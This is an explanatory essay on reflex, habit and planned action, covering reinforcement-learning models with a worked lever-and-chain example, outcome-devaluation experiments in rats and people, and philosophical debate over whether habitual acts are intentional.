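# Knowledge and purpose in systems that act without planning

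## What separates reflex, habit and planned action?

Animals, people and machines often act well without working out what their actions will lead to. A rat that has pressed a lever for food hundreds of times presses it again when the lever appears. A driver reaches home along a familiar road while thinking about something else. An artificial neural network can turn each reading from a robot's sensors straight into a movement, without comparing possible futures. Because such behaviour suits the situation and tends to bring about a particular result, people describe it in terms of purpose, saying that the rat is after food or the driver is going home. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how literally to take such descriptions, including whether these systems have goals, count as agents or know anything that bears on what they achieve.

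Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. Psychologists use "goal-directed" in a narrow sense that excludes the driver on her usual road, and computer scientists use "policy", "value" and "model" more precisely than other people do.

### Four kinds of response

A reflex is a response that a stimulus triggers, that the system did not acquire through the response's effects, and that the system does not guide. A person blinks when a puff of air hits the eye. Pavlov's dog salivates when it expects food. The dog may well have learned that a bell comes before the food, but it did not learn to salivate by being rewarded for it, since the food came whatever the dog did. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, contrast automatic Pavlovian responses like this one with an arbitrary action that an animal chooses, such as pressing a lever. *Models of morality*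 assigns Pavlovian responses to a separate system, which produces approach to attractive things and withdrawal from unpleasant ones. The boundary is not sharp, because some Pavlovian responses seem to change with an animal's hunger or thirst.

A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers without the system considering the outcome. Kool, Cushman and Gershman's *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* gives the everyday example of driving home from work. Someone who has driven the route often enough can do so quickly and automatically, but this becomes a problem when their partner asks for toilet paper and the usual route does not pass the shop. The animal example is a rat with long training at a lever. Under Thorndike's law of effect, the classic explanation of habit, a reward strengthens the connection between the action that brought it and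 the stimuli present at the time. Once the connection is strong enough, those stimuli trigger the action. The strength of a habit therefore depends on what was rewarding and what the action brought about in the past, not on what the agent now wants or believes the action will do, as the lecture notes in Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science's *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* point out.

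In the psychologists' sense, an action is goal-directed if the agent represents the outcome while acting, relies on knowledge of how its choices cause outcomes, and chooses according to how much it currently wants those outcomes. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, take these three conditions from the psychologists Dickinson and Balleine. A woman who goes to the kitchen because she wants a biscuit and knows where the tin is meets all three, and she would stay in her chair after a heavy lunch. A rat with only moderate training at pressing a lever for food seems to meet them too, since it presses less once the food has become repulsive to it. The commuter's drive home is directed at home in any ordinary sense, but it may not meet these conditions. "Purposive behaviour" is the safer term for behaviour directed at an outcome, whether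 or not the system represents that outcome.

Planning means choosing an action by working out, at the time of choice, what the available actions would lead to. The commuter who remembers the toilet paper and pieces together a new route past the shop is planning. As an animal example, Shea and colleagues cite Johnson and Redish's 2007 recordings from rats' place cells, brain cells that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Before a rat chose between two routes through a maze, the cells fired in sequence for one route and then for the other, as if the rat were running each in turn. Shea and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, which seems right.

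Goal-directed action is different from planning, although the two usually go together and many writers treat them as the same thing. An action is goal-directed because of what it depends on, whereas planning is a process. Someone who decided last night to take the early train may board it this morning without reconsidering or working anything out. Her action still depends on a representation of where the train goes and on her wanting to get there.

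### Policies, rewards and cached values

The theory of learning from rewards makes these distinctions sharper. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), starts from an agent that repeatedly observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Sutton and Barto compare it to a psychologist's set of stimulus–response rules, but they also allow it to involve a long search, so a system can have a policy whether or not it plans.

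Reward measures how good things are right now. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, so a state with no reward of its own can have a high value because rewarding states follow it. Many calculations also multiply a later reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step away counts as 9. For Sutton and Barto, the reward signal defines the goal of the learning problem. Whether the system that solves the problem thereby has that goal is disputed.

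An agent can store its estimates of value. A cached value is a stored estimate of how much reward follows an action, with no record of which outcome brings the reward. The usual way to learn one is temporal-difference learning, which corrects an earlier prediction by means of a later one. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a driver who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Five minutes later she reaches her car, sees rain, and expects to need another 35, which makes 40 in all. She need not wait until she is home to learn from this. The two predictions already differ by 10 minutes, and with a learning rate of one half she would raise her estimate for leaving the office from 30 to 35. In general:

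new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the next state − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, and the quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Q-learning, a version that Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a value for each action in each state and uses the value of the best action available in the next state as that state's value. The agent doesn't need to predict the next state, because it acts first, then observes the state it has reached and looks up its value.

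This kind of learning is model-free, meaning the learner has no explicit model of how actions change the environment. A model-based learner has such a model, which Daw and colleagues divide into three parts: the transitions (which action leads to which state), the outcomes found in each state, and the current utility of each outcome. To choose an action, the learner searches forward through the transitions and adds up the utilities of the outcomes it expects.

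### A lever and a chain

A small example shows the difference. Daw, Niv and Dayan analyse a task in which a rat can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, a journal article from the same year as their chapter. Suppose the lever delivers sucrose worth 10 and the chain delivers grain worth 6. The food lands in a tray, and the reward comes one step later, when the rat eats it. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5.

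The model-free learner begins with every value at 0. Its first press leaves the lever's value at 0, because the state that follows, sucrose in the tray, still has a value of 0. Eating then raises the value of that state to 5. On the second round the press leads to a state worth 5, so the lever's value rises to half of 0.9 × 5, which is 2.25, and eating raises the sucrose state to 7.5. On the third round the lever reaches 4.5. The value of the food is gradually passed back to the action that produced it, and with enough practice the lever settles at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the chain at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The planner has learned that the lever gives sucrose and the chain gives grain, and it calculates the same two values each time it has to choose. Both learners therefore press the lever, and an observer could not tell them apart by watching.

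An experimenter takes the lever and chain away and gives the animal sucrose in the tray until the value of the state "sucrose in the tray" falls to 0 for the animal. The value of grain stays the same. The experimenter then puts the lever and chain back.

| Moment | Cached values (lever, chain) | Model-free learner | Planner's calculation (lever, chain) | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 9, 5.4 | presses lever | 9, 5.4 | presses lever |
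| After sucrose loses its worth | 9, 5.4 | presses lever | 0, 5.4 | pulls chain |
| After one further press by the model-free learner | 4.5, 5.4 | pulls chain | 0, 5.4 | pulls chain |

The planner combines two facts it learned on separate occasions, that the lever gives sucrose and that sucrose is now worthless, so it switches to the chain at its first opportunity. The model-free learner still has a stored value of 9 for the lever because it has not pressed it since the change. It presses the lever, receives no reward, and lands in a state worth 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9, and the stored value falls by half that amount, to 4.5. This is less than the chain's value of 5.4, so the learner chooses the chain next.

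One press is enough only because the learner had already encountered the worthless sucrose in the tray. If the sucrose lost its worth without changing the tray state's stored value of 10, the lever would stay at 9 after the first press. The tray state would drop to 5 only when the learner ate the sucrose. The second press would then lower the lever to 6.75 and the third to 4.5, so the learner would need three presses to change its preference. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* makes the same general point that cached values don't change after a shift in the animal's bodily state until the animal next encounters the reward.

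The learner's later good behaviour also hides an error. It still values the worthless lever at 4.5, and because it has stopped pressing, nothing will correct that value. If the grain's value fell from 6 to 4, the chain's value would fall below 4.5 towards 3.6, and the learner would go back to pressing for sucrose it has no use for.

A model is more useful the longer the task. Sutton and Barto describe a rat in a maze with two successive turns and four goal boxes, worth 0, 4, 2 and 3. The experimenter puts the rat directly into the best box, where it finds a reward of 1 instead of 4. If the rat has a model of the maze, it can change its first turn on the next run to reach the box worth 3, though it has never walked from the start to the reduced reward. A model-free rat would have to run the maze again, possibly many times, before it changed that turn.

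Caching takes less computation than planning. With two options at each step, a plan ten steps deep has 1,024 branches. A planner can explore only some of them, but then it may miss a reward or a danger. A cache replaces the whole search with one lookup. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain has both a planning controller and a caching controller, and follows whichever has the more certain estimate. That tends to favour planning early in training, when a single experience can inform every estimate, and caching later, at least for simple tasks and for actions some steps away from the reward. They describe the two controllers as ends of a spectrum, with many hybrids possible in between.

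### What the number leaves out

The 9 stored for the lever came from the consequences of pressing it, and it would be 0 if the lever had delivered nothing. But nobody can work back from the 9 to the sucrose, because different outcomes give the same number. A food worth 10 one step later yields 9, as does an even chance of a food worth 20 after the same delay, or a food worth 9 that arrives at once. Daw and colleagues describe cached values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves", and *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* describes model-free learning as discarding information about the specific outcomes of actions. Some learners store only a cached policy, which links the sight of the lever to pressing it without any number.

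A learner that acts without planning may still know something relevant to its goal. Writers often treat whether a learner plans, whether it represents consequences, and whether it has such knowledge as a single question, but these are separate questions.

Whether a system plans depends on what happens inside it when it chooses, and far-sighted behaviour is weak evidence on that point. Sutton and Barto describe a program that learns noughts and crosses by temporal-difference learning. It comes to set traps several moves deep for a short-sighted opponent, yet it has no model of the opponent and never searches through sequences of moves. (It does look at the board that each of its own next moves would produce, so it is not wholly without foresight.)

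A system can hold information about the consequences of an action without using it. The commuter who drives past the shop knows where it is and remembers everything she would need to plan a stop there, but her driving this evening does not draw on that knowledge. Psychologists call an action goal-directed only if the system represents the action's outcome and the action depends on that representation.

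Knowledge depends on how a system's internal states relate to the world, and planning does not guarantee that those states are accurate. A planner whose model swaps the outcomes of the lever and the chain can reason faultlessly about consequences and still pull the chain to get sucrose. Before the sucrose lost its value, the model-free learner neither planned nor represented sucrose as the lever's outcome. Yet its two stored values ranked the lever above the chain, and this ranking was correct because of what had happened when the learner tried each one. An observer who could read those values would learn which device gives the better reward. Shea and colleagues allow that stored action values "encode an appreciation that a given action will tend to lead to a reinforcer", while holding only limited information about which reward it is and how it will arise. Whether this counts as knowledge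 depends on what one takes knowledge to be, but it is hard to maintain that the learner has nothing like knowledge.

The notes in Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science contain a short argument that behaviour can have a purpose without being planned. On this argument, a habit exists because past actions of that kind brought rewards, and habitual processes exist to let the agent bring about such rewards again, so a habitual action occurs in order to produce them. The argument does not appeal to foresight, but it depends on the claim about what habitual processes are for, which a sceptic can dispute.

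### What "model-free" describes

"Model-free" describes how someone built or trained a system, which doesn't settle what the system has learned. For the lever-and-chain learner, the label also describes what it has learned, because its entire memory is a table of four numbers, one each for pressing, pulling, eating sucrose and eating grain, and no entry links the lever to the sucrose. Larger problems have too many states for a table. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, so the program with which Gerry Tesauro mastered the game in the 1990s used a neural network to apply what it had learned from some positions to similar ones. The temporal-difference rule determines which error such a network must reduce, but not what quantities the network computes internally to reduce it. Those quantities might include information about which events lead to which others.

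*Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system trained with a model-free algorithm can still contain a predictive model. Han and colleagues trained a simulated robot's actions with soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm, and the robot acquired what they call habitual behaviour, which takes no goal as input. The same network also learned to predict what the robot would see next. When they then gave the robot a goal, it searched for an internal setting, which they call an intention, whose predicted observations matched that goal. The robot could then pursue goals without further training. This network could predict because it was trained to. It is harder to tell whether a network that learns from reward alone contains a model, because someone has to look inside it or prove something about it.

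## How do experiments test whether behaviour rests on knowledge of its consequences?

To test whether a rat or person acts on knowledge of an action's consequences, psychologists usually change one fact about what the action leads to and see whether the action changes too. They have mostly had to work from behaviour, whereas researchers can look inside a neural network for a predictive model.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued for a test of this kind because she was dissatisfied with two influential ways of describing animals. The ethologist Donald Griffin wanted his colleagues to accept that many animals think consciously. One of his examples was the caddis fly larva, which builds a case with a staggered front edge out of leaf pieces. If someone trims the edge smooth, the larva cuts pieces in new shapes and restores the stagger. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended describing animals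 in terms of beliefs and desires wherever this helps to predict what they do. Heyes (1987) complained in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology* that both men accept that some behaviour doesn't merit such a description, but neither explains how to recognise it. Plausibility is a poor guide, because people readily see intentions in triangles and circles moving around in a film.

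### Two conditions

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to recognise behaviour that rests on knowledge of its consequences. Philosophers call an explanation intentional if it appeals to mental states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson restate their claim that an animal's action warrants an intentional explanation only if experiments show that a desire and an instrumental belief combined rationally to produce it. An instrumental belief is a belief that a certain action causes a certain outcome.

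Suppose a rat presses a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing brings food. If pressing stops bringing food and the rat can find this out, it should lose the belief and stop pressing. If the food becomes repulsive, the rat should lose the desire and stop pressing, even though it still has the belief. The action must therefore respond to changes in both its link to the outcome and the outcome's value. If the rat keeps pressing despite either change, that belief and desire don't explain why it presses.

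An animal has to meet both conditions because a model-free learner can meet the first. If pressing starts to cancel food and waiting starts to bring it, the learner updates its stored values as it tries each action, until it comes to wait.

### Chicks, pigeons and a moving bowl

Experimenters can break the link between action and outcome by giving away free food. Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others. The experimenter then adds pellets in 10% of the seconds in which the rat does not press. Food follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely, so a rat that was pressing to get food no longer has a reason to press. A harsher test is the omission schedule, in which the response cancels food that would otherwise have come.

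In the 1980s Wayne Hershberger built an apparatus in which a food bowl moved in the same direction as a chick and twice as fast, so the chick could reach the bowl only by walking away from it. The chicks kept walking towards the bowl and got the food only about 30% of the time.

The chicks did worse than a model-free learner, which would have switched to walking away after trying both directions often enough. Their walking towards the food looks less like a habit than a Pavlovian reflex, in which the sight of food makes the chick walk forward regardless of the result.

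Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected to this use of the results. They argued that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself, so an experimenter can always blame a failed prediction on some other assumption. Getting food 30% of the time might be enough to sustain a chick's belief that approaching the bowl brings food, so the chick could fail the test and still have the belief.

This objection needs a limit, or any belief could explain any action. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg gives the example of a man who lights a cigarette because he believes that the theory of relativity is false. The explanation works if he also believes that someone has just asked him about relativity and that lighting up means no in the questioner's language. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, replies that what is known about an organism's senses, nervous system and past experience limits the beliefs we can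 plausibly attribute to it. By that standard, Allen and Bekoff's suggestion about the chicks is quite reasonable, because animals and people often persist with things that work less than a third of the time.

Heyes and Dickinson agree that no single experiment is decisive. Their answer depends on the order of events on an omission schedule, which they illustrate with one pigeon's record. The pigeon had come to peck at a small visual stimulus that always came before food. The experimenters then introduced the omission schedule, under which pecking cancelled the food. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing, so the stimulus no longer signalled food and the pecking died away. Food then followed the stimulus again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

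A belief that pecking brings food can't explain the return to pecking. The pigeon had just received food on several trials in which it did not peck, which was evidence against that belief. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that animals on these schedules may never find out that holding back works better, but this pigeon did hold back, and getting the food led it to start pecking again.

I find this convincing for the pigeon.

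It is less clear whether this carries over to the chicks, because that depends on Heyes and Dickinson's general statement that omission schedules tend to produce such cycles. The chicks' failure also concerns only one belief. A chick that chases a retreating bowl may have accurate information about where the bowl is but lack, or fail to use, information about how its walking affects the bowl.

Allen and Bekoff also doubted that beliefs and desires must always affect behaviour through practical reasoning. A predator's "search image" of its prey or a bee's "cognitive map" might be about something even if the resulting behaviour fails both conditions. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell such a state from one that is about nothing. They argue that evolution fits behaviour to an animal's normal surroundings, so behaviour there will look rational whether or not the animal reasons, and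 only abnormal surroundings can separate the two cases. This is a good argument about evidence, but it doesn't show that a state without such evidence is about nothing. Allen later compared the search for intentionality with early chemistry. Chemists identified gold by its colour, density and hardness long before they knew about atoms, but it would have been a mistake to define gold by those properties. Heyes and Dickinson's two conditions can sort cases in the same provisional way without defining belief.

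### Making the food repulsive

Adams and Dickinson had already devised a test of the second condition, called outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), they trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the food it had earned, and the control group to the free food. (Experimenters usually create an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then making it ill with lithium chloride.) In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food later pressed the lever less than the control group.

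The free food rules out a general loss of appetite or a lingering effect of illness as the explanation. Both groups had learned to dislike a food, so either effect should have reduced pressing in both. Later tests, in which the rats could learn to press for food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The experimenters delivered no food during the main test, a procedure psychologists call extinction. If pressing the lever had produced a pellet that now disgusted the rat, the rat would have pressed less afterwards, even if it had never connected the lever with that food. Without pellets, the rat has to connect the action with the food's new value, as the planner did with the lever and the chain. Pressing declines anyway when no food arrives, so a comparison with a control group is essential.

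Adams reported in 1982 that the effect of devaluation depends on the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. This became the standard evidence that a goal-directed action turns into a habit with practice.

Practice alone does not always have this effect. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so faster pressing earns more. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a delay and the next press collects it, so faster pressing earns little extra. Interval schedules make rats less sensitive to devaluation. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that overtrained rats on ratio schedules still responded to the value of the outcome,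 and that this control appeared to grow with training. Rats that can choose between two responses during training also tend to remain goal-directed. One possible reason is that a rat pressing steadily at a single lever on an interval schedule rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it gets little evidence that food depends on pressing.

### Do habits store values?

Daw, Niv and Dayan identified habits with model-free learning in 2005, in large part because of devaluation experiments. An overtrained rat's lever pressing, like a cached value, stays the same when the food becomes repulsive. Their account of how the brain chooses between planning and caching also explained why behaviour becomes habitual with practice.

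Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue that this identification is a mistake. A model-free learner still chooses by comparing how much reward it expects from each action. On the older view of habit, a stimulus triggers a response without any such evaluation. Miller and colleagues built a model of the older view in which repetition alone strengthens a habit. Whenever the animal performs an action in a situation, the strength of that habit changes as follows:

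new strength = old strength + α × (1 − old strength)

The strength of every action the animal did not perform shrinks by the fraction α. With α = 0.1 and a starting strength of 0, ten presses in a row bring the habit of pressing to 0.65, and fifty bring it above 0.99. Reward does not appear in the rule, so fifty presses for a superb food and fifty for a dull one produce equally strong habits. Reward matters indirectly, because a separate goal-directed controller gets the animal to start pressing.

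Both theories predict that an overtrained rat will press for food it no longer wants. In a model-free learner, unrewarding presses eventually lower the stored value. Under Miller and colleagues' rule, each such press instead makes the habit slightly stronger, and only the goal-directed controller can stop the pressing. A value-free habit also contains less information than a set of cached values, which ranks actions by reward. The habit records only what the animal has tended to do in this situation, which is useful later if the animal had good reasons for doing it.

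Some evidence comes from a task in which people make two choices in a row. Each first choice usually leads to one pair of options but occasionally to another. If a reward follows a rare transition, a model-free learner tends to repeat its first choice, whereas a model-based learner tends to switch, because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the rewarding options. Researchers can use this difference to estimate how much each person relies on each kind of learning. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) discusses three studies that compared these estimates with performance on devaluation tests. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted.

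This result is only moderate evidence against treating model-free learning as habit, because it would also appear if devaluation tests in people mainly measured goal-directed control and barely measured the strength of habits.

### Trying to create habits in people

That second possibility has some support, because overtraining has proved a poor way to create habits in human volunteers. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 16 people for one day and 15 people for three days to press keys for two snacks. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterwards, while the three-day group was less inclined to cut back. When de Wit and colleagues published their paper, this was the only experiment that had shown the effect of overtraining in people.

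De Wit and colleagues failed to find the effect in five experiments run between 2011 and 2016. In the first two, volunteers pressed foot pedals to avoid a shock to one wrist or a loud noise in one ear. The experimenters then disconnected one shock electrode or removed one earpiece, so responding on that side no longer served a purpose. In the third, volunteers learned which key won which coin, and a "stock market crash" then made some coins costly to collect. The last two closely copied the procedure of Tricomi and colleagues.

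| Experiment | Task | Less training | More training | Participants | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | avoid a shock | 2 trials per stimulus | 33 trials per stimulus | 74 | 1.77 |
| 1B | avoid a loud noise | 4 trials per stimulus | 48 or 96 trials per stimulus | 72 | 0.71 |
| 2 | win coins | 32 trials per stimulus | 160 trials per stimulus | 43 | 4.04 |
| 3A | earn snacks | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses | 64 | 3.96 |
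| 3B | earn snacks | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses | 51 | 3.71 |

A Bayes factor of 4 means that the results are four times as probable if training makes no difference to the effect of devaluation as they are if it does. The last three experiments give moderate evidence against an effect of overtraining, and the first gives very little. Experiment 1B gives slight evidence for an effect, but its most heavily trained group was no less sensitive to devaluation than its least trained group.

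In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome. In Experiment 1A, responses to the signal for the disconnected shock fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the shock that was still connected. People still made some responses for the devalued outcome, particularly in the snack experiments, and these may have been habits. But extra training did not reliably produce more of them.

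De Wit and colleagues suggest several reasons why they might have missed a real effect. Tricomi and colleagues tested people inside a brain scanner, which is noisy and possibly stressful, and stress may favour habits. Their instructions may also have mattered. They told volunteers only on the first day that they need not press for food they did not want, so the one-day group had heard this shortly before the test and the three-day group two days earlier. In the replications, volunteers read it every day. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. One diary study found that people took 66 days on average to form a new one, with a range from 18 to 254.

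Habits are easier to find outside the laboratory. In one field experiment, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the same habit did not predict how much stale popcorn people ate in a meeting room. This fits the idea that the setting triggers the response. It is weaker evidence about overtraining, because the experimenters asked people about their existing habits rather than creating new ones.

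### Habits that appear when people are rushed

Another possibility is that the volunteers did acquire habits but had enough time to override them. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that tested this. People learned to press one of four keys for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the stimuli, and everyone learned the new arrangement. When people had very little time to respond, the group with long practice pressed the old key more often than the other group. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

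Hardwick and colleagues concluded that a habit can be ready in the background while a person acts in a goal-directed way, and that it appears in behaviour when the slower, goal-directed process has no time to finish. *The evaluation of devaluation* (July 2026) cites consistent evidence from Luque and colleagues, who found that people took longer to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value. This delay increased with training, but the experimenters could detect it only under time pressure.

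The swapped-key experiment may not measure habit in the same sense as Adams's experiment with rats. No outcome lost its value, and people had to replace one response with another, whereas a devaluation test usually requires them to withhold a response. *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, published in August 2026, compared the two kinds of test and found that the time available to respond affected them differently. It concludes that they seem to measure different aspects of habit, with the first involving choosing an action and the second suppressing one. If so, Hardwick and colleagues' result does not supply the missing human evidence from devaluation, although it does show that long practice leaves people with a response they have to overcome.

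Researchers are also trying to measure habitual and goal-directed control at once. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, taught 60 people habitual sequences of actions while also asking them to make goal-directed choices, some of which agreed with the habit and some of which conflicted with it. A standard devaluation test can't separate the two kinds of control, because a person who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control.

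This ambiguity affects how researchers interpret obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with the disorder often do badly on devaluation tests, and researchers took this as a sign of excessive habits. De Wit and colleagues point to a study in which patients' failures correlated with their knowledge of which response produced which outcome, but not with their knowledge of which response went with which stimulus. That suggests a problem with goal-directed control.

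### What a failed test can show

An animal fails a devaluation test when experimenters find no difference between its responding for a devalued outcome and for a valued one. This null result can have causes other than habit.

The experimenter may be wrong to assume that the outcome has lost its value. Dickinson and Dawson found that switching rats from hunger to thirst affected their behaviour only if they had previously consumed the sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. Similarly, *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, reports that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing in extinction unless they had already eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. Apparently a rat has to learn from experience how much a food is worth to it in a given condition. Until then, it may know exactly what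 the lever delivers and still press because the food seems as good as ever. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues more generally that inadequate devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

Experimenters can check whether the outcome has really lost its value. Adams and Dickinson tested the strength of their rats' aversions, and de Wit and colleagues asked volunteers how much they still wanted each snack. If the outcome has lost its value, the experiment is sensitive enough, and responding still does not fall, then the outcome's current value was not controlling the action during the test. By the psychologists' definition, the action was not goal-directed on that occasion.

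The finding doesn't show that the animal lacks knowledge of the consequences. Like the commuter who drives past the shop, the animal may have the knowledge and not use it, or the knowledge may take effect too late. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, well-practised volunteers pressed the wrong key when rushed but the right one when given a few hundred milliseconds more, so they made the early mistakes despite knowing the new arrangement.

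A positive result is more informative. If a rat presses less for a food that has become repulsive, before it could learn from new presses, something in the rat must connect pressing with that food. But the rat need not have planned, because a policy that takes the current goal as an input could also change its response when the goal changes.

Experiment 1A showed that people can act against what they know. After the test, every volunteer correctly identified which signal had gone with which shock. Yet during the test, some had pressed the pedal to prevent a shock from an electrode that they had watched the experimenter disconnect.

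## Do people who act from habit act on purpose?

A volunteer who presses a pedal to prevent a shock that can no longer come is still doing something, even though it is pointless. If her leg had jerked because someone tapped her knee, the movement would just have happened to her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called explaining this contrast the problem of action. Ordinary speech doesn't help much because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, coughing, sneezing and blushing are also things people do in a weak sense, though they are usually passive when they do them.

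### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson's solution starts from the fact that one event can have many descriptions. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar he doesn't know about. For Davidson, these are three descriptions of a single event. The man turns on the light intentionally but does not alert the burglar intentionally. An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so alerting the burglar is still something the man does.

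"Turning on the light" describes what the man did intentionally because he wanted light and believed that flipping the switch would provide it. This desire and belief are his reason. They explain his action by showing what he saw in it, and according to Davidson they also caused it. Many philosophers of the time thought that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson's 1963 article with demolishing that consensus. His main argument, according to the course notes *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, is that there is no real alternative to treating reasons as causes. Suppose the man also wanted to test a new bulb. He then had two reasons to flip the switch but may have acted on only one, and it is hard to say what acting on that one means unless it caused his hand to move.

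This is the causal theory of action. Some versions replace the desire and belief with an intention or a plan. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* gives their general form as the claim that a person does something intentionally only if she intended to do it.

Every version needs a further condition, because reasons can cause behaviour by accident. *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action* (Kalis and Ometto, 2019) discusses Davidson's own example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. For an action to be on purpose, the desire and belief must cause it in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what that way is.

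### The objection from habit

The commuter whose partner has asked for toilet paper makes a good test case. She leaves work meaning to stop at the shop. At the turn for the shop, she drives straight on, as she does every evening, thinking about a meeting. She remembers the toilet paper when she parks outside her house.

Cases like hers suggest an argument against the causal theory:

1. Something a person does is an action only if a desire and belief, or an intention, cause it in the right way at the time.
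2. In a habitual act, the situation triggers a learned response, and no such state need cause it at the time.
3. Habitual acts are actions.
4. Therefore some actions lack the cause that the theory requires, and the theory is false.

The lecture notes *The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes* support a similar argument with experiments on habit, including the stale popcorn experiment. In another, students who often went to the campus sports stadium raised their voices after seeing a picture of it, though they had no greater wish to speak loudly. Kalis and Ometto also cite a 2007 study by Ji and Wood, in which past behaviour was a better predictor than stated intentions of what people with strong habits did. As acknowledged in the notes, these results don't show what any particular person intended, and laboratory evidence that practice creates habits is weaker for people than for rats.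 But the second premise needs only some cases, such as driving past a turning one meant to take, which most people have done.

A defender of the theory could reject the third premise by restricting the theory to intentional action and saying that habitual acts are not intentional. According to the notes, the defender would gain little by this. The theory would go from a bold claim about all action to the claim that intentional actions are those suitably related to an intention, which is close to a truism. It would also no longer explain how the commuter's driving differs from a sneeze.

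### Looking for an intention

Another reply keeps the theory but drops the words "at the time". The commuter chose this road years ago because it was quick, and that choice built the habit that now takes her past the turning. So an intention she had years ago is among the causes of what she does now. The lecture notes give the example of someone who decides to get fit and exercises whenever the alarm goes off, until exercising no longer requires a decision.

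The notes also show why a past decision isn't enough. Suppose the same person later has a partner who sleeps late, and one morning she finds herself exercising vigorously despite firmly intending not to disturb them. Her old decision is still one of the causes, but it would be strange to say that it makes her exercise on purpose today. Similarly, a bank pays a forgotten standing order because the customer once asked for it, but the customer isn't making this month's payment on purpose. Other habits have no suitable intention in their past. Someone can eat chocolate after dinner as a rare treat and end up with a habit she never meant to form.

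The commuter's present intention is a better candidate. *Introduction* (Bermúdez and Felletti, 2021) describes Santiago Amaya's proposal that a habit links an intention to the usual way of carrying it out. The commuter intends to get home, and her habit supplies the route, so she needs no belief at that moment about which road leads there. Her past success with the route gives her some justification for relying on it. Her full intention was to go home by way of the shop, but the habit supplied a route that took her home without stopping there. Amaya regards such slips as intentional under a description like "driving home along the usual route", even though the driver would have preferred not to do that. But the proposal doesn't cover every habit. The students who raised their voices at a picture were probably not carrying out any intention.

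A third possibility is that the relevant mental states are unconscious. Peter Railton argues that people respond to reasons without deliberating, much as fluent speakers follow grammar. An experienced driver changes down a gear at the right moment, and a storyteller breaks off because she senses that her listeners are uncomfortable. Kalis and Ometto ask what entitles Railton to assume unconscious states exactly where his theory needs them. They also point out that causal theorists usually deny that the climber lets go intentionally by requiring that he reason his way to the act or take his desire as a reason for it. Railton's habitual agents do neither, so it is unclear how their reasons cause their acts in the right way.

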